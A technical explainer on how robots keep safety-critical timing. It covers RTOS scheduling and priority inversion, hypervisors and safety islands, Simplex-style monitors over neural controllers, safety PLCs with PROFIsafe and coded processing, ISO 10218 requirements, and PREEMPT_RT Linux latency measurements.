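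Testing had not prevented the failure. The team saw a reset before the landing but could not reproduce it. Their tests before launch had also assumed lower data rates than the spacecraft achieved on Mars, where the heavier load made the problem more likely. After the first resets on Mars, engineers repeated the same activities in the laboratory for almost 18 hours before they reproduced one.

The resets did little harm. The spacecraft kept the data it had already collected and finished the day's remaining activities the next day. Restarting the computer was safe because the spacecraft was standing still on the ground.

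A similar fault could occur in the three-task robot. Suppose the communications task and the monitor share data, and the communications task locks it for up to 0.05 ms. With priority inheritance, B is 0.05 ms and the monitor finishes within 0.15 ms. Without priority inheritance, the joint controller can interrupt the communications task while it holds the lock, and the monitor may take up to 0.55 ms. That still meets the deadline, so testing would not reveal the fault. But if someone later adds a 2 ms image-compression task with medium priority, the monitor can be more than a millisecond late, even though it has higher priority than the new task.

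Under priority inheritance, the longest blocking time, B, is difficult to calculate when tasks share several locks. Torroni, Kiziltan and Faldella (2018), in *Blocking time under basic priority inheritance*, described their method as the first exact one. Davis recommends that as soon as a task takes a lock, its priority be raised to that of the highest-priority task that ever uses that lock. A task then waits for at most one lower-priority task to release one lock, so B is easy to calculate.

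### Partitions and certificates

The calculation is also valid only if tasks don't corrupt each other's data. Memory partitioning gives each program its own area of memory, and the processor blocks writes outside that area. A bug in the communications code therefore cannot overwrite the monitor's speed limit.

Time partitioning gives each group of tasks a fixed window in a repeating schedule. A program that runs forever can use up only its own window, whatever its priority. But an event may have to wait for the window of the software that handles it. If the safety software gets the first 2 ms of every 10 ms, an event that arrives just after that window closes waits almost 8 ms.

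These partitions often have gaps. Barlow (2019), in *Do You Need a Real-Time Operating System?*, points out that many RTOSes separate only memory areas and time windows. A network card or camera interface can often write to memory without going through the processor, so it needs its own restrictions. Programs on different cores also compete for the same cache, so one program can slow another down without touching its memory. Barlow works for Lynx, which sells partitioning software, but the gaps are real. The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues used divides up the cache and reserves memory bandwidth to limit such slowdowns.

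Some RTOS makers sell a kernel with a safety certificate. QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* states that QNX OS for Safety 8.0 comes with certification evidence for IEC 61508 up to SIL 3 and for the car standard ISO 26262 up to its highest level. A robot maker that buys the licence can use this evidence in its own safety case.

Software doesn't wear out, so certifying a kernel is meant to limit design errors. The certificate is evidence that the developers specified, wrote and tested the kernel strictly enough for the stated level. It does not cover the robot maker's own tasks, their run times and priorities, or the speed limit in the safety monitor. The Pathfinder team misconfigured its RTOS, and a certified kernel can be misconfigured too.

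The hardware that the kernel runs on needs separate safety evidence. In a safety brief for its IGX Thor robot computer, NVIDIA (2026) rates the development process as compatible with SIL 3. But for random hardware faults, the chip as a whole reaches only SIL 2, and only a small protected section reaches SIL 3. A SIL 3 kernel on the chip's main cores would therefore still run on SIL 2 hardware, unless the designer added redundancy.

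### Three ways to put an RTOS beside Linux

Few robot makers want to give up Linux, because most AI software and camera drivers run on it. They can keep it and move the time-critical work elsewhere.

The most thorough separation uses a second chip, called a microcontroller. This is a small computer with its own processor, memory and connections, and it can run an RTOS or a single program. Linux sends targets to the microcontroller, which checks them and passes them to the motor drives. If the only wires to the drives come from the microcontroller, no Linux program can bypass the check. A watchdog on the microcontroller can stop the motors if Linux crashes. The Arduino UNO Q, which Qualcomm lists among its robotics hardware, has a Linux processor and a microcontroller on one board. But a microcontroller is usually too weak to process camera images, so it needs simpler sensors of its own or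 must rely on data from Linux.

A hypervisor separates operating systems in software. It runs directly on the hardware and divides one chip into virtual machines, each with its own operating system, cores, memory and devices. In one version of its robot safety software, NVIDIA runs Linux in one virtual machine for AI and QNX in another for safety-critical functions. This takes one chip instead of two, and data can pass quickly between the virtual machines. But both depend on the same hypervisor and usually the same power supply, so a fault in either can stop Linux and the RTOS together.

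A safety processor on the same chip, often called a safety island, falls between the two. One example is the separately powered safety section of IGX Thor, which runs an RTOS even when the main processor runs only Linux. Qualcomm's Dragonwing IQ10, a robot chip announced in January 2026, also runs sensitive software on an isolated set of circuits (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Qualcomm rates that island at up to SIL 3.

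Linux and the island can share a network. acontis' *Safe EtherCAT controller on the NVIDIA IGX Thor platform* (2026) describes a system in which Linux runs the network that connects the motors and sensors, while the island handles the safety messages. The safety protocol makes this possible by checking each message for errors and delays. If Linux corrupts or delays the messages, the devices at the other end go to their safe state. Linux can therefore stop the robot unnecessarily but should not be able to prevent a stop.

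An island's decisions depend on the information it receives. In an example from NVIDIA, cameras on the walls of a warehouse monitor an autonomous forklift as it loads a trailer. The forklift's own sensors often register the trailer walls as obstacles, which stops the forklift. The island therefore switches off the forklift's onboard protection while the forklift is in the trailer and no workers are in the loading area, and restores it when somebody walks in. An AI model on the main processor detects the workers, and another program restores the protection if the images become unreliable, for example because steam covers a camera. The RTOS on the island can ensure a prompt decision, but the decision will be wrong if the model fails to detect a worker in a clear image.

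### A simple controller behind a complex one

Separation keeps a safety program running, but that program still needs a way to handle a learned policy that nobody can fully verify. In 1994, Lui Sha, one of the inventors of priority inheritance, and his colleagues proposed one called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions while a monitor checks the machine's state. The monitor switches to a simple controller, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, while that controller can still recover the situation.

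Nesti and colleagues built two such systems with neural networks as the complex controllers. The first balanced a pendulum on the end of a rotating arm. A hypervisor split a four-core chip so that the neural network ran under Linux on three cores and everything else ran under an RTOS called Erika3 on the fourth. Linux had no direct connection to the sensors or the motor. The monitor ran every 2 ms and the control task every 4 ms.

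The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the pole back upright. Four numbers describe the pendulum's state: the angles of the arm and the pole, and how fast each angle is changing. Using a mathematical model, the researchers calculated a region of states from which the simple controller can recover. The monitor combines the four numbers into one index, which is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. When the index reaches 1, the simple controller takes over. The neural network regains control only when the index has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching.

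In one test, somebody pushed the pendulum and the network's response made it less stable. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pole, and then the network resumed control.

The timing measurements show why the safety tasks were not on the Linux side. Each step on the RTOS took less than 4 microseconds. The round trip to Linux and back, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.976 ms in 10,000 samples, against a limit of 4 ms. The slowest trip was within 0.024 ms of the limit, and 10,000 control cycles last only 40 seconds, so a longer run could easily include a late answer. The Linux side can be late without the pendulum falling, because the monitor also checks that a fresh answer has arrived and can switch if it has not.

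The safety argument has a gap, because one bad command could push the pendulum from inside the region to an unrecoverable state before the next check. To prevent this, the monitor should test the pendulum's predicted state rather than its current one. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because time and computing resources were tightly limited. They relied on the region being smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. When they varied the model's parameters by 5%, the simple controller recovered the pendulum from every state they sampled in the region, though they note that such sampling is not an absolute guarantee.

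The second system was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a corridor about 20 m long. Its protected virtual machine ran a minimal installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, instead of an RTOS, and had no internet access. The other virtual machine also ran Ubuntu. The protected machine measured distances with a laser scanner every 100 ms. It limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer of three zones and to 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person gave permission to continue.

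When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the protected side triggered a stop within one 100 ms period. In another test, the researchers imitated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, raising the maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more, but the zones slowed it near the walls and it reached the end of the corridor.

That attack was mild, but it exposed a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. The researchers had made the side zones small so that the rover wouldn't keep stopping in a corridor only 2 m wide. They justified this by saying that the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but the attack removed that limit. The rover hit nothing in this run, but an execution boundary should not depend on the software it restrains working correctly. Three of the seven authors have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor, though this has little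 bearing on the timing figures.

The two experiments lead to different conclusions about the RTOS. The pendulum needs a correction every 4 ms, and its safety tasks ran on an RTOS. The rover's limit was 100 ms, and a stripped-down Linux met it in all 3,000 measured cycles, or five minutes of driving. The rover's protection came from a safety program that was simple, had its own sensor and was the only route to the motors. Without an RTOS, the delay had no calculated bound, but at the rover's speed a few extra milliseconds would move it by about a centimetre at most.

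### Neither sufficient nor the only way

An RTOS does not check what its tasks calculate. If a learned policy sends the arm towards somebody's head, the joint controller in the example will carry out the command precisely, every 2 ms. The safety monitor can prevent this only if it has the right limit, a working sensor and a way to remove motor power. The RTOS ensures only that the monitor runs on time.

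Several older and simpler techniques also have a calculable longest delay, so Barlow is right that an RTOS is not always necessary. Barlow suggests simpler schedulers, plain loops or Linux for many products, even though Lynx has sold RTOSes since 1988. However, the article does steer readers towards another Lynx product, and it recommends Linux mainly where nobody needs a timing guarantee.

One is bare-metal code, which runs without an operating system. The program repeats a fixed list of steps, so its longest delay is the time for one full pass. A PLC works on the same principle. The three tasks from the example would take 0.1 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.5 ms in a single pass, too long for a monitor that must run every millisecond. The programmer can split the communications work into five 0.2 ms pieces and do one per pass. The longest pass, which includes the joint controller, then takes 0.7 ms. This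 method needs no scheduler, but Davis notes that such programs are hard to maintain because a change to one step can affect the timing of all the others. An RTOS becomes worthwhile when many tasks with different deadlines share a processor.

Programmable logic chips can give stronger timing guarantees because an engineer configures their circuits for one job, and separate circuits work at the same time without competing for a processor. Nesti and colleagues used one to read the pendulum's position sensors 16,000 times a second. A speed limit built into such a chip can take effect within a fixed number of clock ticks, regardless of what the software is doing.

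The simplest safeguard has no software. An emergency stop button can open a circuit that holds a power switch closed, so the longest delay is the time the switch takes to open. Such a circuit can only cut power, which does not make every robot safe. It can't measure how far away a person is or calculate a safe speed.

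## How PLCs and safety controllers stop a machine

A PLC can do calculations that an emergency stop circuit cannot, and engineers can still work out its longest delay on paper. But a fault in an ordinary PLC can leave a motor running. A safety PLC checks itself for faults, goes to a safe state when it finds one, and is certified for safety functions.

### One scan after another

A PLC repeats the same four steps for as long as it runs. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a tool for proving PLC programs correct, lists them:

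1. Copy all the inputs into memory at the same moment.
2. Run the whole program on that copy.
3. Copy the results to the outputs, which switch motors and valves.
4. Handle network traffic and diagnostics, and reset the watchdog.

One pass through these steps is called a scan and typically takes 1 to 100 ms, according to *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026). An input that changes during a scan has no effect until the next scan, so the program can't treat a safety gate as closed in one line and open in the next.

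This regularity makes PLC programs easier to prove correct. Both tools model the program as an endless loop in which the inputs can take any values at the start of each scan. They check that a rule, such as "the motor is off whenever the gate switch reads open", holds for the first few scans, and then that whenever it holds for a run of scans, it also holds for the next one. Together, the two checks cover every future scan. The proof applies only to the program, so a jammed gate switch or a slow scan can still cause an accident.

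Scans vary in length mainly because the program may take a longer branch or more urgent work may interrupt it, according to Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for the company's S7-1500 PLCs. These PLCs have 26 priority levels, and high-priority work preempts low-priority work much as it does on an RTOS. By default, network communication can take up to half of the processor's time, which can double the length of a scan. So a PLC has an operating system too, and the scan cycle is the part of it that the programmer sees.

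The watchdog limits how long a scan can last. On the S7-1500, the default limit is 150 ms. If a scan takes longer, the PLC stops the program, unless the engineer has written an error routine. In that case, the PLC runs the routine and stops the program only if the scan is still unfinished after another 150 ms. A program that hangs can therefore leave a motor running for about 300 ms, in which time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost half a metre. A later edition of the manual, ManualsLib's *Cyclic program execution*, says engineers can set the limit from 1 ms to 6 seconds. For a dangerous machine, it should be close to the real scan time.

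### The worst case is two scans

Take a PLC with a 10 ms scan. Its input module has a 3 ms filter, which ignores shorter pulses so that electrical noise doesn't look like a signal. Its output module needs 2 ms to switch. If a sensor signals danger at the worst possible moment, the delay builds up like this:

1. The signal takes 3 ms to pass the filter.
2. It passes just after the PLC has read its inputs, so it waits almost 10 ms for the next scan.
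3. The next scan reads the signal, runs the program and writes the new output at the end, which takes another 10 ms.
4. The output module switches after 2 ms.

The total is 25 ms. If the signal arrives just before a reading, the total is only 15 ms, but a designer has to plan for 25 ms. Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image* gives an example of a 10 ms program with a reaction time of 12 ms at best and 26 ms at worst. If the modules connect to the PLC over a network, the total also includes twice the network's update time in each direction.

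The brake acts only after the 25 ms have passed. In the earlier example, a person and a robot approaching each other at 2.6 m/s get 6.5 cm closer in 25 ms. The safety monitor on the RTOS needed 1.1 ms, so it would leave them about 6 cm farther apart. That is useful in a crowded factory, but it matters more that both delays have a known limit.

A PLC can also react to a few inputs without waiting for the next scan. On S7-1500 models, an input that triggers an interrupt starts its own piece of program within 0.09 to 0.4 ms. Siemens recommends this only for a few events, because many interrupts make the timing of everything else harder to predict.

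### What a safety PLC adds

The watchdog in an ordinary PLC detects a program that hangs, but not a flipped bit in memory, an output transistor stuck on, or a short circuit that makes an open gate look closed. In all these cases, the PLC finishes every scan on time while the motor keeps running.

One way to detect such faults is to have two processors run the same program and compare their results. If the results differ, the controller switches off its outputs. Another is to run the program in two different forms on a single processor. The safety versions of the S7-1500 work this way, according to TÜV SÜD's *Report to the Certificate M6A 067803 0019 Rev. 00* (2019). The German testing company approved the system for safety functions up to PL e and SIL 3, even though the processor hardware has only one channel and the report describes its operating system as "non-safety relevant". The input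 and output modules each have two channels.

The operating system needs no certificate because other parts of the system detect its errors. If an output module loses contact with the PLC, it switches off all its outputs without a command. If an input module detects an internal fault, the PLC receives a zero instead of the real signal. If the PLC detects a fault in its own program or memory, it stops, and the output modules switch off their outputs because they no longer receive valid messages.

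All of this depends on zero being the safe value, which is a condition of the certificate. A flying drone could not use this scheme for its motors, because stopping them in flight is not safe. The wiring has to follow the same rule, so a gate switch sends a current only while the gate is closed. A cut wire then stops the machine just as an open gate would.

TÜV SÜD also sets conditions for the engineer who uses the system:

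- Safety-critical signals may pass only through certified components.
- The machine must be able to tolerate a fault for longer than the system's worst-case response time.
- Ordinary parts of the program may not change data that the safety program uses, unless the safety program checks that the data is plausible.
- Somebody must test every safety function completely before the machine goes into service.

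An operator alarm can be the sole means of shutdown only if someone is watching and has enough time to react safely. A robot that can reach a person in a third of a second doesn't leave enough time, so it needs an automatic stop.

The separation also lets an engineer change the ordinary program at any time without affecting the safety functions, so a factory can give a robot a new task every day and keep the same protective stop.

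### From the laser scanner to the motor

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm guarded by a laser scanner. The protective stop then runs through five steps:

1. The scanner detects something inside its protective field, the area of floor that must stay clear.
2. It reports this to the safety PLC over the network.
3. The PLC runs its safety program and decides on a stop.
4. It sends the stop command to the motor drives.
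5. The drives carry out safe torque off, a function that reliably removes the power that produces torque, and spring-loaded brakes hold the joints.

Steps 2 and 4 often use the same cables as ordinary data. A safety protocol makes this acceptable by checking every message at both ends. One of the most common is PROFIsafe, which PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains in detail. It treats the network as a "black channel", which means that the safety argument does not rely on the cables, switches or radio links in between. They may fail in any way, as long as the receiver notices:

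| What goes wrong | How the receiver notices |
|---|---|
| A message is lost or late | A watchdog runs out before the next valid message arrives |
| A message arrives twice or out of order | Its sequence number, called the monitoring number, is wrong |
| A message reaches the wrong device | The code name for that connection does not match |
| A message is altered on the way | Its checksum does not match its contents |

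The checksum is a 32-bit number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International puts the rate of dangerous failures from undetected transmission errors below 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is less than 1% of the SIL 3 limit, which leaves almost all of the allowed failure rate for the scanner, the PLC and the drives.

A checksum alone would accept an undamaged message that is old or meant for another device. PROFIsafe solves this by including the monitoring number in the checksum calculation without sending it. Both ends generate the same sequence of numbers, starting from a value that depends on the connection's code name. An old or misdirected message therefore gives the wrong checksum. Max Walter (2025) of Siemens explained in a lecture that the sequence has to look random because, with simple fixed addresses, some messages that are both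 misdirected and damaged would pass the check more often than the checksum's length suggests.

A simple timer can also fail to detect a growing delay. In Walter's example, the sender transmits every 10 ms, and the receiver restarts a 15 ms timer whenever a message arrives. The first message takes 10 ms to cross the network, the second 11 ms, the third 12 ms and so on. Messages therefore arrive every 11 ms and the timer never runs out, but after a hundred messages the receiver is acting on information more than a tenth of a second old.

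To solve this, the receiver acknowledges each message, and the sender waits for the acknowledgement before it writes the next one. The receiver starts its timer when it sends the acknowledgement. If a new message arrives within 15 ms, the sender must have written it after the timer started, so the message can't be more than 15 ms old.

When a check fails, the receiver replaces the real data with safe values, normally zeros, and the machine stops. A person usually has to approve the restart. The checks detect accidental data errors but don't stop attackers, because anyone who knows the protocol could calculate a valid checksum. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International therefore requires PROFIsafe networks to be behind firewalls in closed security zones.

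### Adding up the reaction time

The designer adds the longest delay of each part of the chain. One part may also fail at the very moment when a person steps forward, and the others notice only when its watchdog runs out. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's method allows for one such failure by adding the largest gap between a part's watchdog time and its longest normal delay. Some invented figures show how it works:

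| Part | Longest normal delay | Watchdog time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | 60 ms | 70 ms | 10 ms |
| Network to the PLC | 8 ms | 28 ms | 20 ms |
| Safety PLC | 20 ms | 32 ms | 12 ms |
| Network to the drive | 8 ms | 28 ms | 20 ms |
| Drive | 9 ms | 15 ms | 6 ms |

The normal delays add up to 105 ms, and the largest gap is 20 ms, so the reaction time is 125 ms. At 2.6 m/s, the person and the robot get about 33 cm closer before braking begins, and the designer must add this to the separation distance. The scanner accounts for almost half of the total reaction time. Drives are usually faster. SEW-Eurodrive's *Fixed response times* gives at most 9 ms for one of the company's safety options to switch off its safe-torque-off output after a fault.

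Shorter watchdog times would reduce the distance, but brief network delays would stop the robot more often. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that frequent unnecessary stops may tempt workers to tamper with a safety function or remove it. A slightly slower stop can therefore be safer if it keeps workers from disabling the function.

### Three ways to stop

Cutting the torque at once isn't always the best way to stop. The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories, and modern drives have matching safety functions:

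| Stop category | What happens | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motor loses power immediately | Safe torque off |
| 1 | The drive brakes the motor, then removes its power | Safe stop 1 |
| 2 | The drive brakes the motor and keeps it powered to hold it still | Safe stop 2, followed by safe operating stop |

A category 0 stop needs the least equipment to work, but the arm coasts until the mechanical brakes engage, and an electric gripper may drop its load. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm, which usually keeps it closer to its planned path.

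That braking depends on the ordinary drive control, which might itself have failed. The safety function therefore monitors the slowdown and cuts the torque if the motor does not slow as it should. As in the Simplex architecture, a simpler function checks a complex controller.

A category 2 stop suits short interruptions because the robot can resume at once. The safe operating stop monitors the motor's position and removes power if the motor moves. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. A humanoid could use a category 1 stop to crouch before it loses power, but its balance controller would have to keep working until it finished crouching.

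### What ISO 10218 requires

The industrial robot standard ISO 10218:2025 says how reliable these functions should be. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the standards expert Matthias Umbreit, lists some of the default levels from Part 2:

| Safety function | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop all hazardous functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
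| Protective stop | Stop the hazards that the protective device guards against | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keep the robot below a set limit of at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop probably has the lowest level because it is a backup to the automatic functions and works only if somebody notices the danger and presses a button. The speed limit makes reaction time less critical, because at 250 mm/s an arm moves only about 3 cm during the 125 ms in the example above.

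Designers can depart from the defaults if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. The standard also defines a class of robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, which usually need only PL b. The European Union formally recognised the standard on 7 September 2026, so a robot that follows it is presumed to meet the EU safety requirements the standard covers.

The previous edition generally required PL d and a circuit in which a single fault could not disable the safety function. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), a preview from the Austrian automation company KEBA a year before the new edition was published, described two alternatives. The first is SIL 2 with hardware that tolerates a single fault, and the second is SIL 2 with a PFHd below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, which means an average of about 258 years of continuous use between dangerous failures. The stop function in the opening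 section, with a total of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷, would just meet the second. KEBA's Markus Winter asked whether this option will lead to single-channel safety controllers in robots, but left the question open.

None of these requirements specifies an operating system. The free preview of Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* shows the contents, the scope and the standards it refers to, and no operating system appears in any of them. The contents include limits on stopping time and distance, and an annex on measuring them. TÜV SÜD's report supports the same reading, since it approves a controller for PL e, above every level in the table, without relying on the operating system for safety. If a maker's safety argument does rely on the operating system, the maker needs evidence for it, and a certified RTOS is one way to get it.

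### A safety PLC cannot judge the task

A safety PLC acts only on what its certified sensors measure, such as whether a protective field is clear, a gate is closed or a joint is below its speed limit. A laboratory robot could pick up the wrong bottle and pour acid into bleach, which releases chlorine gas. If the arm is moving slowly, nobody is inside the protective field and every other safety input is normal, the PLC does not stop the arm.

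An AI model monitoring a camera feed might detect the mistake. Under TÜV SÜD's conditions, an uncertified model can't supply a safety-critical signal, but it can trigger a stop through the ordinary control program. That stop may well work, but nobody can claim a performance level for it.

The PLC's safety also depends on its engineers' assumptions. In one example from PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, car bodies pass a laser scanner as they enter a robot cell. The safety system reshapes the protective field as each body moves, so that the body can pass but a person cannot. If an engineer draws one of those shapes too small, the PLC will still apply it every time.

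### Detecting hardware faults with arithmetic

Running a safety program in two forms on one processor relies on coded processing, which stores numbers so that the program can detect most hardware errors. In the simplest version, the program multiplies every value by a fixed number, such as 97. The value 5 becomes 485 and 3 becomes 291. Their sum is 776, which is 8 × 97, so the answer is 8.

If a fault flips one bit and turns 776 into 792, the program detects the error because 792 is not a multiple of 97. Flipping one bit always changes a number by a power of two, and no power of two is a multiple of 97, so the check catches every single-bit error. A random error that changes many bits has about a 1 in 97 chance of going undetected, so real systems use much larger multipliers.

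Multiplication alone misses some faults. If the processor adds 5 to itself instead of to 3, it gets 970, which is also a multiple of 97. The program therefore adds a label to each variable, for example 11 to the first and 23 to the second. The stored values become 496 and 314, and their sum, 810, leaves the expected remainder of 34 when divided by 97. If the processor adds the first value to itself, it gets 992, and the remainder is 22. The program also adds a number that changes with every scan, which exposes values left over from earlier scans.

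The German software company CODESYS uses coded processing in a software-only safety PLC. CODESYS's *Virtual safety controller according to IEC 61508 SIL3 without hardware binding* describes two software channels that run one after the other on the same processor core. The first runs the original safety program, the second runs a coded version of it, and the controller constantly compares their results. It also monitors the order of steps in the coded version to detect any that are skipped or repeated. A tool from CODESYS's partner SIListra Systems generates a coded channel from the original program's source code.

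Because both channels come from the same source code, comparing them doesn't detect design errors. If an engineer types a speed limit of 2,500 mm/s instead of 250, both channels will use the wrong limit and their results will still match. The coding also needs careful testing, because a compiler can rearrange the arithmetic in ways that leave errors undetected. Developers inject faults to look for such gaps.

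### Safety PLCs on ordinary computers

CODESYS (2025) announced on 24 January 2025 that TÜV SÜD had certified its virtual safety PLC. The first version worked with the safety protocol PROFIsafe. *Virtual safety control now with FSoE certification* (CODESYS, 2026) reports that the certificate was extended to a second protocol, FSoE, in March 2026. The controller can run safety functions up to SIL 3 on any computer with a 64-bit x86 processor, Linux and a container engine (software that runs programs in separate packages).

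Siemens announced certification of its own virtual safety PLC, the S7-1500V F, in March 2025. It reaches SIL 3 and PL e without special hardware on the host computer, and pilot customers were already using it, according to Automation World's *Failsafe Virtual PLC* (2025). Audi uses Siemens' virtual PLCs with certified safety functions in production at its Böllinger Höfe plant in Germany. They run on local servers and replace hardware PLCs in the body shop, which builds the body of a Lamborghini model.

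Coded processing doesn't make an ordinary computer keep to precise timing. *Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design based performance optimization methods in cyber-physical systems* (2025) compared the jitter of network messages from different PLCs, measured as the standard deviation of the time between messages. The jitter was 37 microseconds for a hardware PLC and about 280 for two software PLCs that ran stably on virtualised computers. A third software setup had almost the same jitter, 293 microseconds, but ran unstably. Standard deviation is a poor measure of the rare long delays that trip a watchdog.

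Late messages can stop the robot unnecessarily but should not prevent a stop, as with the safety island that shares a network with Linux. This is true only if the designer used the watchdog times to calculate the separation distance.

A strong execution boundary therefore needs some special hardware, but the central computer can be an ordinary one. Siemens' safety PLCs were already using single-channel processors when TÜV SÜD issued its first report on them in 2013. A virtual safety PLC still needs certified sensors, certified input and output modules, and drives with safe torque off, because those devices stop the robot if the computer freezes.

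The safety program also has to stay small and simple. Coding a large neural network in this way would make it run far slower, and would check only that the hardware had calculated the network's output correctly. A correctly calculated output could still be a dangerous command.

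## How well Linux and ROS 2 keep time

A virtual safety PLC can run on ordinary Linux because a late message only stops the robot. Most robot programs lack this safeguard, so a long delay in a humanoid's balance controller or an arm's speed monitor running on Linux can itself cause an accident. The Linux kernel determines when each program gets the processor, and in many robots ROS 2 then determines which part of the program runs first, so urgent work can be delayed at either step.

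### Why an urgent task waits on ordinary Linux

By default, Linux gives every task a fair share of the processor. Siewior's *Theory of operation*, part of the kernel's documentation, explains that a task that becomes ready may then have to wait while the current one keeps running. If an engineer gives an urgent task a real-time priority, the scheduler chooses it as soon as it is ready, unless a task of equal or higher priority is running.

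Real-time priorities work on any Linux kernel, but an ordinary kernel often can't switch tasks straight away. When kernel code takes a spinlock, a common kind of lock, it turns off preemption on that processor core until it releases the lock, so even the most urgent task has to wait. Interrupts also cause delays. When a device such as a network card sends a signal, the core stops its current task to run the kernel's code for that device. The kernel puts off part of this work until just after the first response, but often still does it before going back to any task. A burst of camera images arriving over the network can therefore delay a joint controller, whatever the controller's priority.

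### What PREEMPT_RT changes

PREEMPT_RT puts most of this kernel work under the scheduler's control. An urgent task can interrupt most kernel code that holds a lock. If the urgent task needs the same lock, the kernel applies priority inheritance, the fix used on Mars Pathfinder. The immediate response to most interrupts only wakes a thread, which does the rest of the work at a default priority of 50 on a scale from 1 to 99. A joint controller with priority 80 can therefore interrupt that thread. A few parts of the kernel still can't be interrupted, including the scheduler and the lowest level of interrupt handling.

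Engineers still have to choose thread priorities carefully. A joint controller that gets its sensor readings over the network depends on the network thread, so other urgent work must not delay that thread.

PREEMPT_RT began in 2005 as a set of patches that Thomas Gleixner and a growing team maintained outside the main kernel. On 20 September 2024, Gleixner (2024), in *[GIT pull] sched/rt for v6.12-rc1*, asked Linus Torvalds to enable it for the ARM64, RISC-V and x86 processor families. Torvalds merged the change within hours, according to Larabel (2024), in *Real-Time "PREEMPT_RT" Support Merged For Linux 6.12*. The change added one line of configuration for each processor family. Whoever configures the kernel must still switch PREEMPT_RT on, as heise's *Real-time capable Linux 6.12 released* notes, so a robot with a recent version of Linux doesn't necessarily use it.

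### A drone controller on a Raspberry Pi

Giacomossi, Tomasic and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux*, measured how much difference it makes. They used a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer with four processor cores, to run the part of a drone's controller that keeps the aircraft level. The controller had to run 250 times a second, or once every 4 ms. The researchers reserved a core for it, locked its memory so Linux could not move it to disk, and fixed the processor's speed.

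To imitate the load from vision and planning software, they ran matrix calculations, filled much of the memory and made the kernel switch constantly between tasks. They tried eight scheduling settings on each of two kernels, with and without this load, which makes 32 runs of 10,000 cycles each. The table gives the longest delay under load between the moment when the controller should have started and the moment when it did, in microseconds (µs):

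| Scheduling of the controller | Standard kernel | PREEMPT_RT kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, default priority | 8,626 | 9,015 |
| Normal, raised priority | 9,424 | 4,351 |
| Real-time, first in first out, priority 50 | 700 | 160 |
| Real-time, first in first out, priority 99 | 1,848 | 224 |
| Real-time, round robin, priority 50 | 787 | 225 |
| Real-time, round robin, priority 99 | 472 | 182 |
| Reserved time, 400 µs per cycle | 345 | 209 |
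| Reserved time, 800 µs per cycle | 443 | 197 |

In the study, normal scheduling allowed a delay of 9.4 ms. Real-time scheduling alone, on the standard kernel, kept the longest delay below 1.9 ms, and adding PREEMPT_RT cut it to 225 µs at most. PREEMPT_RT without real-time scheduling still allowed a delay of 9.0 ms, so a robot maker who installs it but forgets to set the priorities may gain nothing. The abstract reports a reduction of nearly 88% right after mentioning delays of more than 9 ms, but that reduction was from 1,848 µs to 224 µs, both measured at real-time priority 99.

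A quick test could easily mislead that robot maker. In the run with the 9.4 ms delay, half of all delays were no longer than 101 µs. A test on an idle robot would have favoured the wrong kernel, because without extra load the standard kernel's longest delay was shorter than PREEMPT_RT's in five of the six settings with real-time priorities or reserved time.

Even with the best settings, PREEMPT_RT and real-time scheduling, the load raised the longest delays from 51–135 µs to 160–225 µs. Giacomossi and colleagues suspect that the cores were competing for the shared cache and main memory. They did not test this separately, but the explanation fits what engineers know about such chips. A scheduler cannot prevent this competition by choosing which task runs next.

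Their explanation for the long delays on the standard kernel is less convincing. They traced two activations of the controller. One started 7 µs after the timer's signal, and the other started after 117 µs because a kernel thread called ktimers had to run first. They attribute the slow route to the standard kernel. However, according to Siewior's *How realtime kernels differ*, a standard kernel normally handles such timers directly, while PREEMPT_RT passes them to that thread by default. The slow trace may therefore show a PREEMPT_RT kernel running the controller with normal scheduling. This would change the reason for the measured delays, but not the measurements.

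Drone makers have traditionally used a microcontroller with an RTOS for this job. Giacomossi and colleagues did not test one, but they cite earlier work that puts the worst jitter of a typical model at about 10 to 20 µs. The Raspberry Pi's longest delay, 225 µs, was therefore at least ten times as long, although its processor's clock runs eleven times as fast. This delay hardly matters for a 250 Hz loop, because it is 5.6% of a cycle. Even if every cycle were that late, a loop with a crossover frequency of 10 Hz would lose less than one degree of phase margin. With a delay of 9.4 ms, however, the motors would follow an old command for more than two extra cycles.

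The drone in this study was simulated on the same computer, so the figures leave out the time needed to read real sensors and command real motors. Ordinary Linux drivers can add delays with no known limit. The study suggests bypassing them for the fast control loop, which loses some of the convenience of Linux.

### The longest measured delay is not a limit

Giacomossi and colleagues write that PREEMPT_RT "consistently bounded" the delay at 225 µs. But each run lasted only 40 seconds, so a rare, longer delay may not have occurred in that time.

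If something has not happened in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its probability is below 3/n. For 10,000 cycles, that limit is 3 in 10,000. A 250 Hz loop runs 900,000 times an hour, so a longer delay could still occur up to 270 times an hour. A week-long test without a longer delay would only show, with the same confidence, that such delays occur less than about once every 56 hours. These limits also assume that the robot's real workload is no worse than the test workload.

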